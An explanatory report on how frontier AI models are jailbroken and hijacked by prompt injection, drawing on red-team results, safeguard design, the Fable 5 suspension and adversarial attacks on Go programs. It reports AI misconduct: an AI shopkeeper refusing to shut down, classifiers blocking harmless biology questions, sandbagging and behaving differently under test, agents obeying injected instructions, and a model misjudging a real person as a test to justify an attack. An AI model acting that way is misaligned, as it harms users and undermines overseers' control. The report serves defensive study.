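One of the journalists also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand over to a human, and it refused. That may have been right, since a customer has no authority to close a shop, but refusing the same request from the people in charge of Vendo would be a serious fault.

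## Can determined attackers still get past the best-defended models?

Specialists can still get past the safeguards of the best-defended models, but it now tends to take them hours instead of minutes. Some other leading models remain easy to break. AI agents may also follow instructions hidden in the material they read.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test companies' safeguards by acting as attackers, with the companies' cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of this work. The testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tried, and the jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

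Finding a jailbreak had become much harder in at least one case. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. A novice might also struggle to use the answers. AISI's measure of success doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

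The 40-fold increase comes from a single pair of models, in one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI's attacks took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can cheaply remove these models' trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

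Later results don't show that the time needed has kept rising. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the July 2026 launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

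These later attacks concerned hacking, so their times aren't directly comparable with the seven hours for biology. But OpenAI had tried hard to find such weaknesses itself. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, work that would take a single chip about 80 years.

### What a $14,000 jailbreak means

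FAR.AI tested four companies' leading models against the same set of attacks in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, into complete attacks, trying 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

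| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The dollar figure is the estimated average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by trying random combinations with FAR.AI's tools. About one random attack in 16 was universal against Grok 4.5, so an attacker wouldn't have to try many. For hacking requests alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that breaking Grok costs $24.

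The $14,000 is instead a calculated minimum cost, because FAR.AI never broke those two models. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. FAR.AI used this kind of reasoning to calculate the minimum, so it depends partly on how many attacks the team tried. If they had tried 10,000 and all had failed, the minimum would have been much higher, even though the models would have been no safer.

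Random search is also much less effective than a skilled attacker. Against Grok, 77% of the expert attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. An expert who can learn from each failure should do better still. If such an expert charged $200 an hour, the seven hours AISI needed for its harder model would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's minimum.

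AISI can break every system it tests, while FAR.AI failed to break two, because FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's responses. One of those methods was AISI's automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, announced in February 2026. AISI broke GPT-5.5 in six hours, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, though OpenAI's updates may also help explain the difference.

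FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, described the test on a podcast as a minimum standard, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, and FAR.AI doesn't present its result as proof of security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that passed, to help with cyberattacks.

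More jailbreaks probably exist than have been published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but forbid the finders from publishing them without permission. Google DeepMind, Meta and Grok's developer exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

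For public safety, the best-defended model may matter less than the worst-defended one that is capable enough to be dangerous, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. A company's next model also isn't necessarily safer in every respect. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains, and often worse.

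Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still give defenders time. Other developers usually match a new ability later and more cheaply, sometimes with weaker safeguards. AISI argues that until they do, defenders can use the ability themselves and prepare for its misuse.

### How layered safeguards work

Developers of the best-defended models combine refusal training with other safeguards around the model, so that an attacker has to beat several at once.

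Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers look for signs of misuse in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier detects a risky request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice about the switch. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' conversations for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

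GPT-5.6's larger versions have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other systems scan certain conversations for unsafe answers or look for suspicious patterns across several conversations.

Suppose a model has three layers of defense, and each misses one attack in ten. If the layers fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But an attack that gets past one layer may be more likely to get past the next, particularly if both are language models trained on similar text. More than one attack in a thousand would then get through.

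When OpenAI tested its models without their outer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. Any recent improvement in the whole system's resistance therefore probably came mostly from those safeguards.

### What safeguards cost innocent users

A filter strict enough to catch most attackers will also stop many innocent people, because the same question can come from a criminal or a student. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

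That can still mean a lot of mistakes. If 100 out of a million sessions are malicious and the classifiers trigger in 5% of all sessions, they would affect 50,000 sessions, at least 49,900 of which would be innocent.

The filters also affected some subjects much more than the average. In June 2026, an anonymous tester at seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small, but its results are consistent with Anthropic's account in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). According to that account, the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

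In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still wouldn't answer questions on subjects like virology and toxicology, so professional biologists benefited much less than people with everyday medical questions.

With the next version, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% figure overstates how much better the filters became at distinguishing attackers from other users.

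### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Before the release, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for a reward and found none, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic judged that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

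Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Pliny had published screenshots of answers on subjects such as explosives and cybersecurity. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. It also said that talking the model out of a refusal leaves the separate classifiers working. That distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product.

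In another report, researchers at Amazon described how they got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

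Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. He also cites a Politico report that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new models.

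Anthropic later tested whether the Amazon finding had given anyone a new ability. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

These were Anthropic's own tests, but an outside expert also played down the finding. According to the blogger Simon Willison (2026), Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, confirmed that the supposed jailbreak had been a routine programming request. Still, officials had some reason to worry about even a minor bypass, because they couldn't know whether someone would extend it to more dangerous tasks.

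In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one known technique and doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. Anthropic also reported that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier interrupted more harmless programming work than the old safeguards did.

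The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In its draft, Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would probably score zero too, so the scale supports Anthropic's side of the dispute.

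Anthropic reported that tests of Fable 5.1 found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest of the scale's five levels, so the statement doesn't rule out that testers found a less serious one.

### Why nobody promises an unbreakable model

Anthropic doesn't expect its new filter, or any other, to stop every attack, and considers making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks "probably impossible". OpenAI likewise says no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker. Both companies have an interest in lowering expectations, but independent testers agree. Davies reported that AISI had broken every system it tested, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers consistently find ways around safeguards.

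One reason is that developers can't test every possible input. FAR.AI's 67 building blocks alone allow more than 100 million combinations, and its researchers tried 1,500 of them. An attacker needs only one input that works, so a developer has to stop every dangerous input, including those nobody has thought of.

A more realistic aim is to make jailbreaks hard to find, limited in what they unlock and quick to repair. An attack that takes a specialist seven hours and works for a week is much less useful to criminals than one that anybody can copy indefinitely. Quick repair depends on the company learning about an attack soon, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave want better ways to report jailbreaks.

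### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A jailbreak gets a model to help when it shouldn't, even when it is clear who is asking. Prompt injection, which reaches an agent through the material it reads, instead gets the model to treat a stranger's text as though it had the authority of its user or developer. Researchers whom Willison quotes call this mistake "role confusion". They found that changes people would barely notice can completely alter whose words the model takes a text to be. Until models can reliably tell whose words they are reading, the researchers expect developers to keep fixing one attack only to face another. Better refusals can't solve this problem by themselves, because the model would often be right to follow the same instruction if it came from the user.

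OpenAI's models have become much better at resisting attacks, at least those the company already knows about. The system card gives each model a robustness score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The table shows 1 minus each score, which is roughly how often the attacks succeeded. "Connectors" link a model to outside services, and "function-calling" lets it operate software tools.

| Model | Attacks through connectors | Attacks through search and function-calling |
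|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 10.3% |

The second column is higher partly because OpenAI used stronger attacks in those tests. The decline is impressive in both columns, but resisting known attacks, like those in FAR.AI's fixed collection, is a minimum standard, because a model that resists all of them may still fail against a new one. So OpenAI has also trained an AI called GPT-Red, which is particularly good at prompt injection, to invent new attacks.

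Progress at Anthropic has been less steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection test.

Even a low success rate can be dangerous when many agents read the same material. If a million agents read a page with a hidden instruction that works 0.1% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 1,000 of them. Repeated attacks also increase the risk to a single agent. If it meets ten separate attacks, each with a 9% chance of success, it has about a 61% chance of falling for at least one.

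Developers can reduce the damage by restricting what an agent may do without permission. OpenAI trains its models to follow rules about when to ask the user for confirmation, especially before high-risk actions. However, this relies on the model to ask, and the attacker may already have misled it. A safer design would use ordinary software outside the model to hold every payment or outgoing message until the user approves it. That would make the agent slower and less convenient, and users who have to approve dozens of routine actions a day may stop reading the requests.

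## Would greater capability protect an AI from human manipulation?

Greater capability would probably make an AI harder to manipulate, but nobody has shown that it would be enough on its own. Being more persuasive than people is a different skill from being hard to fool. Go programs far stronger than any human have lost to an opponent that a novice can beat, which is the clearest warning that capability may not be enough.

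### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to enclose territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by completely surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program, called the adversary, purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, one that was no longer learning. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's neural network to see how it would respond, but couldn't see the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

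The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. The researchers then added a simple rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But a new adversary trained against the repaired program found a deeper flaw.

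The new adversary lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour even on a powerful home computer.

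The adversary was otherwise very bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it in both games recorded in *Human games*, the project's online collection. So the adversary had learned to exploit one weakness in KataGo without becoming a better player than KataGo.

People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes Pelrine as a strong amateur. Without a computer's help during play, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine captured the ring in the other game but lost because the bot had enough points elsewhere. Pelrine also won a game after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a top human player beat almost any opponent. The trick also won six of nine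 games against a different program, Leela Zero.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and within months the old adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on examples of the attack. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker to find new tricks and training KataGo to resist them. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

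| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row used a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. The others used variations on the ring. A human player would handle these variations about equally easily, but a program that had trained on one version could still lose to the next.

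Training against a known attack took little computing power and worked well against that attack, and new attacks then took more computing power to find. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a more efficient way to find attacks might eventually lead to a robust Go program.

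### What carries over to language models

The Go results show that an AI can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit. They also show that an attacker who is no more capable than the target can succeed, given enough chances to find what works. Both points apply to language models, but we can't infer the size of the danger for them directly from Go.

In some ways, a language model should be harder to defend than a Go program such as KataGo. Users can send a language model any text, whereas a Go player can only place a stone or pass. A language model also has to help almost all of its users and refuse only a few, while KataGo never has to help its opponent.

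Other differences favour the language model. KataGo can't notice that its opponent is playing strangely and ask why, or stop the game and call for help. Tseng and colleagues suspect its weakness came from playing only against itself, which may have left it with little experience of unusual strategies. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, including accounts of confidence tricks. Unless the model's weights are public, its developer can also limit how often strangers query it, whereas the Go researchers could play against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they liked.

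### Evidence that capability helps

The best evidence that capability protects language models comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. In more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, they had one language model try to jailbreak another using methods that imitate human attackers. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were better attackers and were harder to jailbreak. The success rate fell quickly once the target's score was higher than the attacker's.

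The researchers turned this pattern into a formula. They converted each test score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and subtracted the target's log-odds from the attacker's to get the capability gap. If *s* is the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds within 25 tries, their typical result was:

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

They assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on the test. The formula then gives these success rates:

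| Target's test score | Human attacker's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If this forecast is right, people will gradually lose the ability to talk capable models into misbehaving. But it is an extrapolation, because no humans took part and the strongest attacker scored only about 62%. People also learn from one another's successes, which the attacking models didn't do. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of how their developer had trained them. The newest models in the study may also have done well partly because their developers had spent more on safeguards.

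The formula would also have failed badly in Go, where a far weaker attacker beat its target in nearly every game. The Go attacker had trained against that target, while the attackers in the jailbreak experiment relied on general ability. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their formula might not hold if someone could train a weak model into a strong attacker, but they note that models trained this way have often done poorly against newer targets.

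Even if the formula holds, people can use AI to attack AI, so a person with a capable open model would no longer be the weaker side. The attackers' success was most closely related to their scores in social sciences such as psychology, which suggests that skills that help an AI persuade people may also help it manipulate other AIs.

### Evidence that capability isn't enough

Capability has made much less difference when the attackers are people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in test scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Davies, who works on AISI's attacks, says people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to refuse harmful requests. He has not yet seen evidence that this is the main reason safeguards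 have improved, and instead credits companies' investment in defences.

A later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gave almost the same result for prompt injection. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but a pattern that weak could easily arise by chance among 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on the science test, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini.

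Comparisons of models from the same company also conflict. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, Anthropic's larger models were more robust than its smaller ones. But in *INFUSE* (2026), another test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5 Nano. A small model may sometimes resist an attack only because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions, in which case making it more capable would at first make it easier to hijack.

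Experiments that vary a model's size help separate the effect of size from other differences between models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models that sorted text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. When the task was judging film reviews, the attack worked almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. In spam detection, however, one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size. Size therefore did not reliably protect these models, which had no safety training.

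Size helped more when the researchers trained the models to resist attacks, because larger models learned from fewer examples and were often better at resisting modified attacks. At every size tested, doubling both sides' computing power still favored attackers. But this advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders of very large models might eventually have the advantage.

More recent studies haven't settled the matter. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested how well 21 models learned a task from examples in a prompt that researchers had tampered with. Among models that could otherwise do the task well, those with more capacity tended to withstand more tampering, but this is a narrow kind of attack. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), larger models also tended to resist jailbreaks better, but with only seven models the trend wasn't statistically significant.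 Jailbreaks succeeded twice as often against a Mistral model with seven billion weights as against a Llama model with three billion.

The AI systems that guard a model also need to be robust. AISI notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the attacker writes in a language or code that the model can process but its weaker monitor can't. Upgrading the model without upgrading the monitor could therefore make the whole system less safe.

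### More time to think

A capable model can also spend longer reasoning before it answers, which should give it more chance to notice a trick. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite inserted text meant to make it answer wrongly. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions. More reasoning often lowered the attackers' success rate towards zero, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks.

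More reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. The arithmetic problem had one right answer, but the developer's rules on harmful requests left questions open that a model can't settle by reasoning. Attackers could often find a wording that didn't clearly break the rules.

Other results are also mixed. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers the competition AISI used, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and extra reasoning time made almost no difference to o3-mini. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) adds that longer reasoning can make a model less robust if attackers can see the reasoning.

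In Go, too, having KataGo examine 10 million positions per move instead of 4,096 cut the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%, but KataGo still evaluated each position in the same faulty way.

### Could a capable AI repair itself?

FAR.AI, which did much of the Go work, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that even superintelligent systems might never become robust. Better AI gives both attackers and defenders new methods, so the balance between them might not change. Intelligence hasn't made humans immune to manipulation either, though they evolved among others who tried to deceive them. Some cult members have given up their possessions, freedom and even their lives.

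FAR.AI estimated a 35% chance that adversarial robustness is never solved, a 20% chance that it is solved before transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy), and a 45% chance that it is solved afterwards. FAR.AI counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit an AI to cause a catastrophe, even if minor tricks still worked. These estimates are subjective and predate reasoning models and the strongest of today's safeguards.

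FAR.AI raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI could find and fix its own flaws. It could attack copies of itself millions of times, work out why some attacks succeeded and retrain itself before anyone else found the same flaws. The history of secret codes is somewhat encouraging. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for centuries, but the encryption standard the United States adopted in 2001 had withstood two decades of scrutiny when FAR.AI was writing.

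The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go tested self-repair on a small scale, and the repaired program, KataGo, still lost to new attackers. But KataGo could only train on more examples. It couldn't work out the general idea behind the ring attack, which a person can explain to a beginner. An AI that understood the general idea behind its mistakes might fix a whole class of them at once, and this is the best reason to expect future systems to do better than KataGo.

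To protect itself by repairing its own flaws, an AI would have to find every serious one before attackers with similar tools did. Its developers might also reasonably forbid it to change its own weights, because an AI that someone had already manipulated could make the manipulation permanent.

FAR.AI worries most about the helper AIs that developers use to train and check a more powerful one, such as reward models. A model in training can learn to exploit a reward model's errors instead of behaving well, and making reward models larger doesn't reliably make them harder to exploit. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the middle-sized of three reward models was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better as the models got larger.

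### People and AI systems as targets

People and AI systems are vulnerable in different ways, so neither is simply easier to manipulate.

| | A person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| After a failed attempt | Remembers it and grows suspicious | Starts the next conversation afresh, unless it has a memory or someone keeps records |
| Number of attempts | Usually few | Possibly thousands, on identical copies |
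| Practice beforehand | The attacker has no copy of the target | The attacker can practise on similar models, or on an exact copy if the weights are public |
| Outside advice | Can ask a friend or sleep on it | Can check only what its designers let it check |
| Repair | Can learn from the experience, but nobody can patch them | The developer can retrain every copy or add a filter |
| Inspection | Nobody can read their thoughts | The developer can examine the network's internal activity |

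The attacker's main advantage over an AI is the ability to try again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. But in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so attackers didn't seem to be running out of ideas.

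Monitoring takes away much of this advantage because failed attempts can count against the attacker. Suppose that each failed attempt also has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. The attacker's overall chance of success then falls from near certainty, with unlimited attempts, to about 9%. If the attacker can open ten accounts, it rises again to about 61%. A ban is therefore much more useful when new accounts are hard to get, for example because the company checks identities.

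Bans don't stop attackers from practising on other models, but such practice may not help much against the best-defended ones. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model at least 44% of the time, while no attack that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus. An attacker would therefore gain most from practising on a model that is already hard to attack.

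The developer's main advantage is being able to repair every copy at once, whereas a company that warns its staff about a scam has to rely on each of them remembering. The developer can also look for clues inside the network, which nobody can do with a bank clerk after a fraud. Wang and colleagues found that a few places in KataGo's network responded very differently to ring positions, which suggested where the flaw lay. But a repair based on one attack may stop only that attack, as the Go defences showed, while a person who has lost money to one scam may become wary of others that look different.

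### Lying to an AI about its situation

Someone can also manipulate an AI by lying to it, without finding any flaw in how it reasons. A user might claim to be a doctor, or say that a manager has approved a payment. A more capable AI should be better at noticing when a story contradicts itself or known facts. But if an honest doctor and an impostor type the same words, no AI, however capable, can tell from the words alone which one is the doctor. It would need other evidence, such as a verified account or a call to the hospital.

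If few users lie, even an AI that is good at detecting lies would wrongly doubt many honest people, just as a warden's false alarms could outnumber the bad decisions it prevented. An AI that acted on every suspicion would be hard to fool but nearly useless. An AI would do better to help with low-risk requests and ask for proof when a lie could do serious damage.

There is more direct evidence about one kind of deception, the artificial situations researchers create to test models. AISI reports that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. For example, GPT-6 Astra usually noticed that its results were fabricated in the simulated hacking challenges. Such a model might therefore be harder for outsiders to fool with a fake scenario.

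A model that can recognise a test is also harder for its developers to check. It could behave well only while it thinks someone is watching, or hide a dangerous skill by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, but as of December 2025 it had not caught one sandbagging unprompted. It also tried to detect sandbagging from models' written output and from their internal activity. Both methods were less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task than with small models.

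Suspicion can also lead a model to the wrong conclusion. Mythos 5 treated a real software maintainer as part of an exercise, and that mistake helped it justify an attack. A model that often suspects it is being tested may be easier to convince that a real victim is imaginary. A model needs to judge its situation accurately to be protected, and a high rate of suspicion doesn't show that it can.

### Getting an answer or changing an aim

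Most of this evidence concerns getting a model to do one thing it shouldn't, not changing its goals. If someone tricks a system with stable goals into revealing a secret, its goals stay the same, and it may work against that person as soon as it notices the trick.

However, an attacker may not need to change a system's aims. KataGo was trying to win the games it lost, and the adversary beat it by making losing moves look like winning ones. Someone could likewise give a capable AI false information that made a harmful action seem to serve its goals. This would work only while the AI believed the information, so the danger would be greatest for actions it couldn't undo, such as deleting records or transferring money.

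There is little evidence on whether manipulation can redirect an AI lastingly. Dziemian and colleagues' competition comes closest, since attackers had to make an agent act against its user, but each agent had only one turn to act, and nobody measured whether it would have kept serving the attacker. The AI shopkeepers worked for weeks while customers tried to manipulate them, but their aims came from written instructions, which may be much easier to override than aims trained into the weights.

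In a better experiment, researchers would train an agent to pursue a harmless goal across many different tasks, then let people spend several weeks trying to turn it towards another. The researchers would need to check what the agent did after the conversations ended and after someone corrected any lies it had heard. If it still pursued the new goal, the attackers would have changed what it was trying to do rather than just misled it for a while.
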